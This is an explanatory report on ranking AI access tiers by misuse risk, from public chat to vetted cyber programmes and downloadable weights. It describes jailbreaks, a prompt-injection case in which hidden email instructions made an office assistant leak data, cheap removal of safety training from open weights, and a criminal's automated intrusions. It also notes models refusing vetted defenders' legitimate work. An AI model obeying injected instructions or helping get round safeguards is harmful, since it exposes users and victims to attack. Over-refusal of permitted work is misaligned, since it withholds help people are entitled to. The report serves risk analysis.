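# Ranking access tiers for AI models by misuse risk

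## What access tiers are and what ranking them involves

An access tier is a level at which an AI company lets people use one of its models. Four things define it: the model, its safeguards (measures that stop or limit harmful use), the people who may use it, and the conditions they accept in return. The companies with the most capable models now run several tiers at once, usually including a public tier with strict safeguards. Other tiers have fewer safeguards and admit only users whose identity and work the company has checked, and some products give customers finished results without direct access to the model. Ranking these tiers by misuse risk means working out which of them does most to help someone cause deliberate harm. This is hard, partly because "riskier" has at least three meanings.

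A security engineer who has patched a publicly disclosed flaw in some web software might ask a model to write a small program that exploits the flaw, to check that the patch works. A criminal planning a break-in would type much the same words. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how GPT-5.5 handled a request of this kind. On the public tier, a warning about possible cybersecurity risk appeared, or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a script that checks which version of the software is installed. On the tier for vetted defenders, the same model wrote the exploit, with notes on running it and on fixing the flaw. It declined when next asked to try the exploit on a live system, and that request yielded a tool only on a third, more permissive tier.

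The engineer and the criminal can word the request the same way. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says that in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and similar work, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A model cannot reliably tell this from the text, so a company that wants to serve the engineer must also look at the account, which it does through access tiers.

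### Why the question became practical in 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In 2026 leading companies began to withhold their strongest models or offer different versions to different users. On 7 April Anthropic gave selected companies an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, for defensive work (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number of organisations at about 40 and contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to give thousands of verified users a more permissive model. Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic launched a successor in two versions. It released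 Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In August OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because safety tests showed it had hacking ability, and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an existing model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When different groups hold different versions of the same model, someone has to judge which version poses the greater misuse risk.

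### The basic terms

An AI model such as GPT-5.5 is a computer program that turns an input, like a question, into an output, like text or code. Its weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and they determine how it responds, so whoever has a copy of the weights has the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone can now run R1 on their own computers or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the copies after any such release.

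With hosted access the company keeps the weights, runs the model on its own machines and answers requests. These may come through a chat app or through an API, a channel by which other software sends them. (Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for apps. The wider sense is more useful for tiers, since in both cases the company can see the traffic and cut somebody off.)

A company can safeguard a hosted model by training it to refuse some requests, checking users' identities, monitoring accounts and banning some of them. It can also use a classifier, a separate automated system that scans requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. On Fable 5, when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

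A company building access tiers can leave a classifier off for one group of customers, but a trained refusal stays in the model. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported that after it removed the outer safeguards for vetted defenders, the model still refused some of their requests. It therefore trained a permissive variant, a version that refuses less in one field. A scheme that gives vetted users a model with fewer safeguards, by either method, is called a trusted-access programme.

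A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. Most jailbreaks work on only some requests. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it can be reused. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model answers as fully as if it had no restrictions.

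Something is dual use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses, like the engineer's exploit. In biology, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change affects the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Dual use is also a matter of degree. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, with ransomware in the prohibited class, log analysis in the benign class, and two grades of dual use in between.

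A bundle is a set of capabilities and tools that a user can get only together. For example, under the biology programme that Anthropic announced in June 2026, approved researchers were to get Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on. Someone who joins for help with protein design also gets the rest of the unlocked biology, plus everything Fable 5 does for ordinary users, including long stretches of unattended work. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a developer cannot give different users different abilities and must release or withhold a dual-use model as a whole. Tools also belong in the bundle. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) traces recent gains in capability to systems that combine models with tools and operating environments, so a model that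 can run commands on a computer is a different bundle from the same model in a chat window.

The baseline is what a malicious user could already do with other available models and tools, and uplift is how far access takes that user beyond it. Anthropic illustrates both with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Suppose a jailbroken model found the flaw in December 2021 and no other tool could. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks would treat that as severe. The same finding today would be rated zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

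Researchers measure risk from different baselines, which makes their figures hard to compare. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, start from attackers who use little or no AI. Clymer and colleagues start from a world in which the developer has not released the assistant. Bengio and colleagues describe "marginal risk", which counts only what a release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. A tier could look alarming against the first baseline and nearly harmless against the last. The last seems the most useful for comparing tiers, since a person whom one company turns away can try another. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a series of small increases, each acceptable when it happened, that add up to a large one.

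### Five things on which a tier's misuse risk depends

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Five factors affect the risk of an access tier.

A tier's misuse risk depends most obviously on how many people hold it and on their skill, money and intentions. As of October 2026, the broadest tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a scheme for security professionals, had no default cap on users, while the narrowest allowed up to 25. An accurate count would also include people who gained access through theft, sharing or resale without the company's approval.

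Misuse risk also depends on what a tier lets its holders do, which is a matter of both the model's ability and what it is permitted to do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, its permissive variant in May 2026, mainly to refuse less, and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. A moderately capable model that complies may be more useful to an attacker than a highly capable one that refuses.

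How easily users can get around the tier's limits depends partly on how long it takes. Clymer and colleagues propose to measure this with a red team, people whose job is to evade the safeguards, by recording how many harmful requests each member gets answered relative to the hours they spend. A limit that can be broken is still useful if getting around it takes longer than the model's help would save, because a sensible attacker will not bother.

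The fourth consideration is the baseline, or how much all this adds to what the attacker already had. CyberScoop observed that Fable 5's weaker stand-in, Opus 4.8, still offers cyber capabilities that are "impressive – though not unique", and for misuse risk the "not unique" part matters more. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it designed Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find. There is less reason to block searches for flaws that those models can find, though the classifiers still block many of them as a safety margin.

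The last factor is how much harm a successful attack would cause. The narrowest tier in Anthropic's scheme exists for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, where misjudging one user could cause far more harm than a break-in at a small shop. Murray and colleagues measure harm as economic damage per year, while Clymer and colleagues leave the unit open and mention deaths as an alternative. It is not clear how to rank a cyber tier and a biology tier on one list without first choosing a unit.

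These five cannot simply be added together. In Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks, scoring stops if a technique takes an attacker no further than existing tools, however easy the technique is to find and use. What prevents misuse also differs by tier. It is almost entirely the limits where anyone can open an account, and the choice of who gets in on a vetted tier with most limits off.

Murray and colleagues use four factors for cyberattacks: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Any calculation has to translate between these factors, which describe attacks, and the five above, which describe a tier. In their nine scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk that AI caused. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the pattern is a reason to be wary of rankings based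 only on the model's capability.

### Three meanings of "riskier"

Is Mythos 5 riskier than Fable 5? It depends on what one is asking.

Misuse risk can mean risk per user, the harm expected from an average account. OpenAI's remark in August that "Models running with reduced safeguards carry risks beyond standard model usage" is closest to this sense. Mythos 5 may well rank higher by this measure, because each account holder can do more with it. But screening lowers the risk. If vetting kept out every bad actor and every thief, the misuse risk per user would be close to zero, whatever the model could do.

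Misuse risk can also mean the total risk across all users. A public tier with a tiny risk per account can then carry more risk than a vetted tier with a few hundred holders, because so many more people use it. Murray and colleagues' models estimate risk in this sense, as the expected damage from all attackers of a given type.

The remaining reading concerns the worst plausible case. Clymer and colleagues argue that, for a deployment to count as safe enough, the developer must put an upper bound on the risk that would emerge over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a universal jailbreak that spread widely would give unvetted people access to something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch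 before anyone uses them at scale. On this reading, the public version could be more dangerous than the vetted one, even though it is safer request by request. The vetted version has different worst cases, such as a stolen account at a firm with permission to attack critical systems.

Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift that roughly match these readings. AI can make each attack more likely to succeed, which raises the risk from any one malicious user. It can increase the number of attacks, which raises the total risk. It can also help attackers hit larger and better-defended victims, which matters most for the worst case. A tier might provide a lot of one kind of uplift and little of the others.

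The order in which a company lists its tiers, from public to most restricted, is not in itself a risk ranking. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) bases such an order on the principle that access should narrow as systems become more capable and consequential, from anonymous use of learning tools to use of frontier systems by vetted organisations. If the narrowing works, total risk need not rise with capability, and it might even fall. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) comes closer to a risk ranking by suggesting that developers grade dual-use requests by how likely malicious use is and how much damage it would do. Even then, a company considering one more applicant mostly needs to know the risk per user, while a government deciding whether to tolerate a release needs to know the total risk and the worst case. The two could correctly rank the same pair of tiers in opposite orders.

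## How risk changes from finished outputs to downloadable weights

A company can offer the same model in several technical forms. Some customers receive only the results of a finished job. Others chat with the model, send it requests from their own software, let it work on a computer as an agent, train it further on their own examples, or download its weights. Users gain control roughly in that order, while the company sees less of what they do with the model. Once users have downloaded the weights, the company also can't take the model back. The order is therefore a reasonable guide to risk per user, but a worse guide to total risk, because the forms that give the most control also take the most skill and equipment, and fewer people use them.

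### Structured access and the release gradient

Early debates about releasing AI models were mostly about which code and models to publish and which to hold back. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that a model is a tool as well as a piece of information, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. Shevlane called this structured access. It requires use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what. It also requires controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot escape the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

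Publishing only part of a model does not achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could get no text without that code, but if they found a substitute online, they had the whole chatbot. Shevlane concluded that with dual-use software there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough for only the good uses.

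*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases from 2018 to 2022 on a scale from fully closed through staged, hosted, API and downloadable to fully open. Releases nearer the open end let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but leave its developer with less control over the risks. Solaiman treats gating, which means admitting only selected people, as a separate choice from the form of access, and a developer can gate hosted, API or downloadable releases. The scale predates today's agents and has no level for products that return only results.

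### Products that return only results

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product of this kind. Claude Security searches a customer's code for flaws, and since August 2026 its scans have run on Mythos 5, which Anthropic otherwise reserves for vetted defenders. Business customers on the Enterprise plan can turn it on and connect up to eight code repositories. Claude reads the code, writes a threat model (an account of how the software is deployed and who could reach it), scans for flaws and re-examines each finding before reporting it. The customer gets each flaw's location, a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot prompt Mythos. To discuss a finding or write the patch, the customer uses a model their organisation already has.

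The user chooses which code to scan and can edit the threat model, which affects what Claude flags and how it rates each finding. Anthropic runs the scan and can see the code and the findings. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, the product does not support zero data retention, under which Anthropic would keep no record. Anthropic can turn the service off or switch it to a weaker model, but it cannot take back findings already delivered.

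Other companies can build security products on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic sorts these products by who directs the model. In a managed service, the company's own staff use Claude to do security work, and the customer receives finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, the customer operates a tool built for defence but can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Any other customer product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model, is unconstrained. In October 2026 Anthropic was taking applications for managed services and for constrained products on the lowest of its vetted cyber tiers. It did not yet allow unconstrained products. Each service or product needs its own approval.

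Anthropic argues that "the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model", because a malicious user can then try to steer it. It considers the risk much lower if the user can receive only a patch or a security alert. A customer of a patching tool cannot ask for an exploit instead.

The argument seems right about steering. Jailbreaking usually means trying a prompt, reading the reply and trying again, which is hard for a customer who cannot prompt the model. (The editable threat model still offers a limited way to steer the scan, since text that the user writes there reaches it.) But the argument leaves open how useful the result itself is to an attacker. A Claude Security finding explains how someone would reach and exploit the flaw, under what preconditions and with what effect, and it can include a diagram of the attack path, so an attacker would only have to write the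 exploit.

Models have become good at that remaining step, turning a known flaw into an exploit. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, with five attempts at each. Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code in 181 of the 250 trials (72.4%). Help Net Security calls the jump in ability real but narrower than it sounds, and an attacker with a weaker model would presumably do worse. Still, someone who gets a list of flaws from one product can use any other model to try to write the exploits.

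Restricting what customers may scan therefore helps protect the public. They may scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan, and an attacker gains little from a list of flaws in their own software. But this rule is contractual. For repositories outside GitHub, the scanner needs only an address and a token that lets it read the code, and a customer could supply both for a copy of somebody else's software. The rule also makes an exception for open-source components inside a company's codebase. If Claude finds a new flaw in a widely used library, the customer learns of a flaw in many other companies' products too.

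The protection depends on the kind of output. An alert about a break-in in progress gives an attacker almost nothing, a patch at least points to the faulty lines, and a full finding is close to a set of instructions. Anthropic has given reasons to think the risk is much lower, but it has not given a measurement of the difference.

### Chat, programming interfaces and agents

In a chat app, the user writes the prompt and can rephrase a request as often as the company allows. The company chooses the model, its standing instructions and its filters. It can read the conversation, cap the number of requests and close the account. It can also tighten the safeguards for everyone at once, because every request passes through its machines.

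Chat gives each user little control, but it reaches by far the most people. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) separates a system's availability from whether people can use it, which depends on cost, ease of use and how well it serves their needs. A closed model with a simple interface can reach more bad actors than published weights that few people have the hardware to run. The paper's example is a man who had used ChatGPT before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025.

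With an API, the user writes the software around the model. That software can send thousands of requests unattended, supply its own standing instructions and pass the answers to other programs or people. The company can still monitor and limit the traffic or cancel the key, but how much it sees depends on the contract and on any intermediary, such as a cloud platform. Anthropic normally requires members of its vetted cyber programme to let it retain their data, but organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally without retention. On Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock, people could not yet review automated safety alerts, so Anthropic admitted only organisations with such an exemption.

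Someone who collects a large number of a model's answers can also copy part of the model through distillation, which means training a new model on those answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have copied its models this way, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI. The developer can stop further copying by cancelling the account, but it has no control over a copy already made.

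An agent takes actions as well as giving answers. The user sets a goal and grants permissions, and the model runs commands, opens files and uses other services. A company that hosts the model can see the instructions and any results returned to the model, but much of the activity may happen on the user's or victim's computers. The company can stop the agent by cutting off the model, but it cannot undo a break-in. Hurel and colleagues cite a criminal who used Claude's ability to run code to automate reconnaissance, the theft of login details and the penetration of networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations.

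With agents, an outsider can also misuse access that someone else holds legitimately. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's office assistant Copilot leak a company's private data. Vetting the account holder does not prevent this technique, called prompt injection, so an agent tier needs limits on what the agent can read and do as well as on who may start it.

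### Fine-tuning and downloadable weights

Fine-tuning is extra training on examples that the user chooses. A company that offers it through an API keeps the weights, can inspect the examples and can delete the fine-tuned model. But fine-tuning gives the user more lasting control than a jailbreak, because the model stays changed after the session ends. It can also weaken a model's safeguards when the user intends no harm. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that small and seemingly innocent changes can have this effect, and that standard tests often miss it.

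Anyone who downloads the weights can do all of this without the company seeing the prompts, the answers or the retraining, though it may know who downloaded the file. Safeguards that depend on the company's servers no longer apply, and the refusals trained into the model are cheap to remove. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (2023) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The main remaining obstacle is running the model. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that published components are of no use until someone makes them accessible, and large models need expensive hardware. Running it gets easier when another company hosts the model for paying customers or someone distils it into a smaller one.

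A developer can require people to apply before downloading a model's weights. This creates a record and deters some people, but a single recipient can pass the file on. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Solaiman notes that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

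Once weights are public, the developer cannot move them to a stricter tier. On a hosted tier, the company's server checks the account, applies the filters and runs the model for each request, so any change the company makes applies to every user's next request. Downloaded weights run on the user's own machine without these checks, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer can publish a safer version or tighten the licence, but nobody has to switch to the new version, and malicious users will ignore the licence. Özcan and colleagues report that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

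The decision to publish therefore has to allow for everything that people might later do with the model. Shevlane observed that a technology's impact can depend on complementary technologies that arrive after its release. Better tools for agents, for example, can make old weights more dangerous. A company that provides only hosted access can respond to such developments. Published weights also become part of the baseline for measuring every later model's uplift, so the measured uplift falls even though no one is safer.

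### How researchers have rated each kind of access

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, rated six risks at seven levels of access. The first two levels are a model that nobody outside the developer can use and a model that the developer has only described in a paper. The next two are query access, which includes ordinary chat, and modular access, which lets researchers see more of the inside of a hosted model. The last three are gated downloads, ungated downloads and full openness, which includes the training data. Many models that people now call open are not fully open in this sense, because their developers publish only the weights.

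| Level of access | Malicious use | Compliance failure | Human out of the loop | Capability overhang | Race to the bottom | Reinforcing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium-high |
| Paper only | Low | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Low |
| Query API | Low-medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Modular API | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high |
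| Gated download | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ungated download | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | Medium-high | High | Medium |
| Fully open | High | High | High | High | High | Medium |

Compliance failure means that developers or users do not follow the rules and safeguards meant to manage the model's risks. "Human out of the loop" means that a model acts without human checks. Capability overhang means that a model has abilities its developer did not foresee. A "race to the bottom" is competition that leads developers to neglect safety.

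The risk of malicious use never falls as access widens, and gating a download does not change the rating. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that gating helps to trace users but does little to stop them. The risk of reinforcing bias peaks at query access, where a biased model reaches a vast audience that cannot look inside it. It is lower for downloads, which fewer people use and more can inspect. Two other risks also dip in the institute's ratings, although it concluded that only bias fluctuates. Competitors can learn more about a model from a published paper than from query access, so the risk of a race to the bottom falls from medium to low between those levels before rising again. Capability overhang also falls back to low at the API levels, where the developer can monitor use and revoke access.

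The Institute for Security and Technology rated the risks of bias and malicious use on different grounds. For bias, it took the number of users into account. For malicious use, it considered mainly how much money and expertise an attacker would need at each level of access, which is closer to risk per user. If it had counted users there too, it might have rated query access as riskier. The ratings are judgements based on working-group meetings, a survey, interviews and the institute's own research over six months in 2023, not measurements of how often misuse occurred.

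RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix of May 2026 is more detailed but narrower. It covers outside evaluators (companies and independent researchers who test closed models for safety) and leaves out open models and government regulators. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rated a risk high if a kind of access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be significantly harder, medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

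In their assessment, permission to change a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, carries the most risk overall. They rate it high for tampering, bypassing safeguards and "weaponisation", the use of the model to do real-world harm. Query access is among the least risky kinds, with a medium rating for weaponisation but a high one for jailbreaks. Every kind of access carries some risk, which increases if credentials are stolen or accounts are left open after a project ends.

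These ratings are not a ranking of commercial tiers, because evaluators work under contract and often see material that no customer does, and much of the matrix deals with theft of the model or of knowledge about how to build it. The paper calls its ratings indicative, but it and the Institute for Security and Technology agree that risk rises sharply once people can alter a model. Both relied on expert opinion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

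### Tiered release of open weights

If developers cannot withdraw weights, they can decide more carefully which ones to publish. Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could remain open to all. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, as with medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

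Their strongest evidence for common standards comes from two models released in 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so the two models may have differed in that respect. But if they were similar, Anthropic's caution achieved little. Tiered release has the same problem, because it reduces misuse only to the extent that developers of comparable models also adopt it.

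But openness also has benefits. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists transparency, a wider distribution of power and scientific research that closed models do not permit. Solaiman warns that a few rich companies, mostly Western, could decide how systems used worldwide behave. The economic benefits are harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models and argued by analogy from open-source software, which, according to one study, will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run.

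The main disagreement is over how much of this would survive under tiered release. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that hosted access with suitable controls can deliver many of the same benefits. It adds that the benefits take time and investment, while a single person can cause harm quickly. In response to the worry about power, Shevlane says that governments could regulate decisions about access, or developers could hand them to other bodies. Neither reply fully addresses the case of a researcher who criticises a company and depends on it for access. Some people want their own copy of a model because a company can revoke hosted access, though that same power makes hosted models safer.

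Verified downloads give trusted researchers that independence but rely on every one of them to keep the file secure. One leak turns the restricted tier into an open one. Özcan and colleagues hope that developers will eventually build safeguards that survive retraining into the weights, or remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, but they describe both techniques as early-stage. Until they work, a developer that gates a download should assess its risk as though the weights might one day be public.

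## The tiers that AI companies offer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran access tiers in 2026, mainly in cybersecurity. A company can create a tier by changing the safeguards around a model, by passing risky requests to a weaker model, or by training a permissive variant. Anthropic mostly changes the safeguards and passes risky requests to a weaker model. OpenAI changes the safeguards for most defenders and trains permissive variants for a smaller group. The choice of method affects misuse risk because it determines what an attacker gets when a safeguard fails.

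### One model with different safeguards

The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 tiers differ only in the fields that the classifiers cover, so most users would never notice. Anthropic reported in June that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the safeguards that replace its answers, and that in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5. Somebody who uses Fable to write accounting software has access to nearly everything a vetted defender does.

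Anthropic has used the name "Mythos 5" for versions with different safeguards, so comparing tiers requires checking which safeguards each version has. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for organisations that maintain critical software, got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. The version planned for biologists kept those safeguards, and the June announcement called it Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

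Anthropic can quickly change the safeguards for one field and one group of users without retraining the model. Larger customers in its vetted cyber programme can assign permissions by role or workspace, so two colleagues can use the same model under different limits.

The drawback is that both groups share whatever refusals Anthropic trained into the model. Strict refusals would hinder the vetted testers, so Anthropic presumably relies more on classifiers to prevent misuse of the public version. The model still has some trained refusals, and Anthropic warns approved users that both these and the classifiers may block work that their tier allows.

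### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

At launch, Fable 5 redirected flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 if they concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like attempts at distillation. Anthropic argued, in part, that an answer from a good model is more useful than a refusal.

Sending flagged requests to another model also makes false alarms less disruptive, so a company can set its classifiers more broadly. Anthropic set them most broadly in biology, where it sent most requests to Opus 4.8, harmless or not, to release Fable sooner.

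An attacker who triggers the fallback gets an answer from a model that anyone could already use directly, so the answer provides no uplift. The risk comes from requests that the classifiers miss, which the full model answers.

### Training a permissive variant

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model, to reduce the trained refusals that vetted users still met. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a program that bypasses the password prompts on an Apple computer and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with this request. Sol refused it, both with its normal safeguards and without the outer ones, and so did the previous variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

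The example seems typical. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, Sol complied with 1.5% under normal safeguards and 2% without the outer ones, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95%. Trained refusals therefore accounted for nearly all of the difference in compliance for requests of this kind.

A variant can differ from its parent in skill as well as in willingness to help. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and chaining exploits together. If an attacker did more damage with GPT-5.6-Cyber than with Sol, it would be hard to know how much of the extra damage came from the model's willingness and how much from its skill.

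Keeping the variant separate gives the public model some protection. Someone who gets past Sol's classifiers still has to overcome the model's trained refusals, and can reach the variant only through an approved account or by stealing its weights. But anyone who stole those weights would have a model that already refuses less.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. An account can therefore be in a tier below the ordinary public one.

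### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

To decide what Fable 5 should block, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four categories.

Prohibited use includes ransomware, programs that wipe data, most other malware, data theft, sabotage of physical systems such as water supplies, and attacks on the internet's routing and naming systems. Defenders regularly use a few of these techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits them because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do and the potential harm is high.

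High-risk dual use is the everyday work of people who break into systems with permission, such as penetration testing, writing exploits, cracking passwords, moving from one compromised machine to another, and testing industrial controls, telephone networks or payment systems. It also includes finding flaws that other widely available models would not easily find. Anthropic expected to block all of this on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

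Low-risk dual use leans towards defence, and includes scanning internet-facing systems, gathering public information about a network, and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic is not very worried about this category, but much of it fell within Fable 5's safety margin, which was wider than that of earlier models.

Benign use covers secure coding, debugging, installing patches, reading logs, responding to incidents, reverse-engineering malware, and studying for a security qualification. Anthropic does not intend to block any of this, though the safety margin blocks some of it. Fraud, cheating at games, and bypassing CAPTCHAs fall outside all four categories, and separate classifiers handle some of them.

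One of these boundaries depends on which models Anthropic's competitors have released. If another company releases a model that finds the same flaws as Fable, searching for those flaws moves from high-risk to low-risk dual use, even though Fable hasn't changed. A ranking of tiers based on these categories can go out of date for the same reason.

### What Anthropic's cyber tiers unlock

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. The tiers differ in permissions, but all three cover the same models: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

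Defense Access is for security teams, open-source maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. It covers investigating attacks, analysing malware, writing rules that detect intrusions, and checking whether reported flaws are real. Anthropic already classed much of this work as benign, so for many users the tier mainly removes false alarms. Checking flaws goes beyond that benign work, because the surest way to confirm a flaw is often to write a working exploit.

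Red Team Access unlocks most of the high-risk category for organisations whose core work is offensive security. A red team attacks its own employer or a client, with permission, to expose weaknesses. Members may carry out penetration tests, imitate known attackers, and write exploits and offensive tools. Up to 75 people in an organisation can have this access.

Specialized Access adds authorised attacks on critical systems and research into the most severe techniques. Running a power grid does not qualify a company for this tier. Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, because they defend their systems rather than attack them.

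Every tier bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic's general usage policy also applies, so this list is not complete.

The list of uses prohibited under Red Team Access is noticeably shorter than the prohibited category for Fable 5, and it omits malware development and antivirus evasion. A red team needs both of these to imitate a real attacker convincingly, so Red Team Access probably allows at least some of what Fable 5 prohibits outright. If so, the step up from the public tier is larger than a move from one category to the next. The ban on stated malicious intent stops only people who state their intent. In these tiers, the assurance that a target has agreed to an attack comes mainly from the entry checks and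 the contract.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started earlier and has changed its tiers more often. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described a pilot in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could write software unattended for hours or days. OpenAI's classifiers were hindering legitimate security work, and individuals could verify their identity to reduce this friction. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

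In April OpenAI added more levels and a model variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest level. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the variant as more willing to do security work and able to analyse compiled programs without their source code. That ability helps defenders study malware and would also help attackers study commercial software.

By May OpenAI had the three levels at which the security engineer's exploit request got such different responses. It reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for a small group that protected critical infrastructure. At the middle level, for verified defenders, it still blocked requests to steal login details, stay hidden in a network, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. The security newsletter CyberMaterial reported that in June OpenAI improved GPT-5.5-Cyber but limited the new version to about 30 partners.

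The present arrangement dates from August. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, which is a new name for Trusted Access for Cyber, according to its help pages, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models without the outer safeguards that normally screen security requests, and OpenAI recommends it to most of them. Daybreak Red gives access to the specialised variants for exploit work and security testing. Axios reported that many defenders had complained of high refusal rates across the leading models, which explains why OpenAI wanted a tier beyond Blue.

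According to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*, approved users can let the variant search the web, run commands and operate a computer. They cannot fine-tune it, which removes one way to weaken its remaining safeguards.

The model offered under "Daybreak Red" can also change. In August it was GPT-5.6-Cyber. On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that a few approved Red customers would get it first and all Red customers over the following weeks. A company that passed the checks in August could therefore have a much stronger model by the end of the year.

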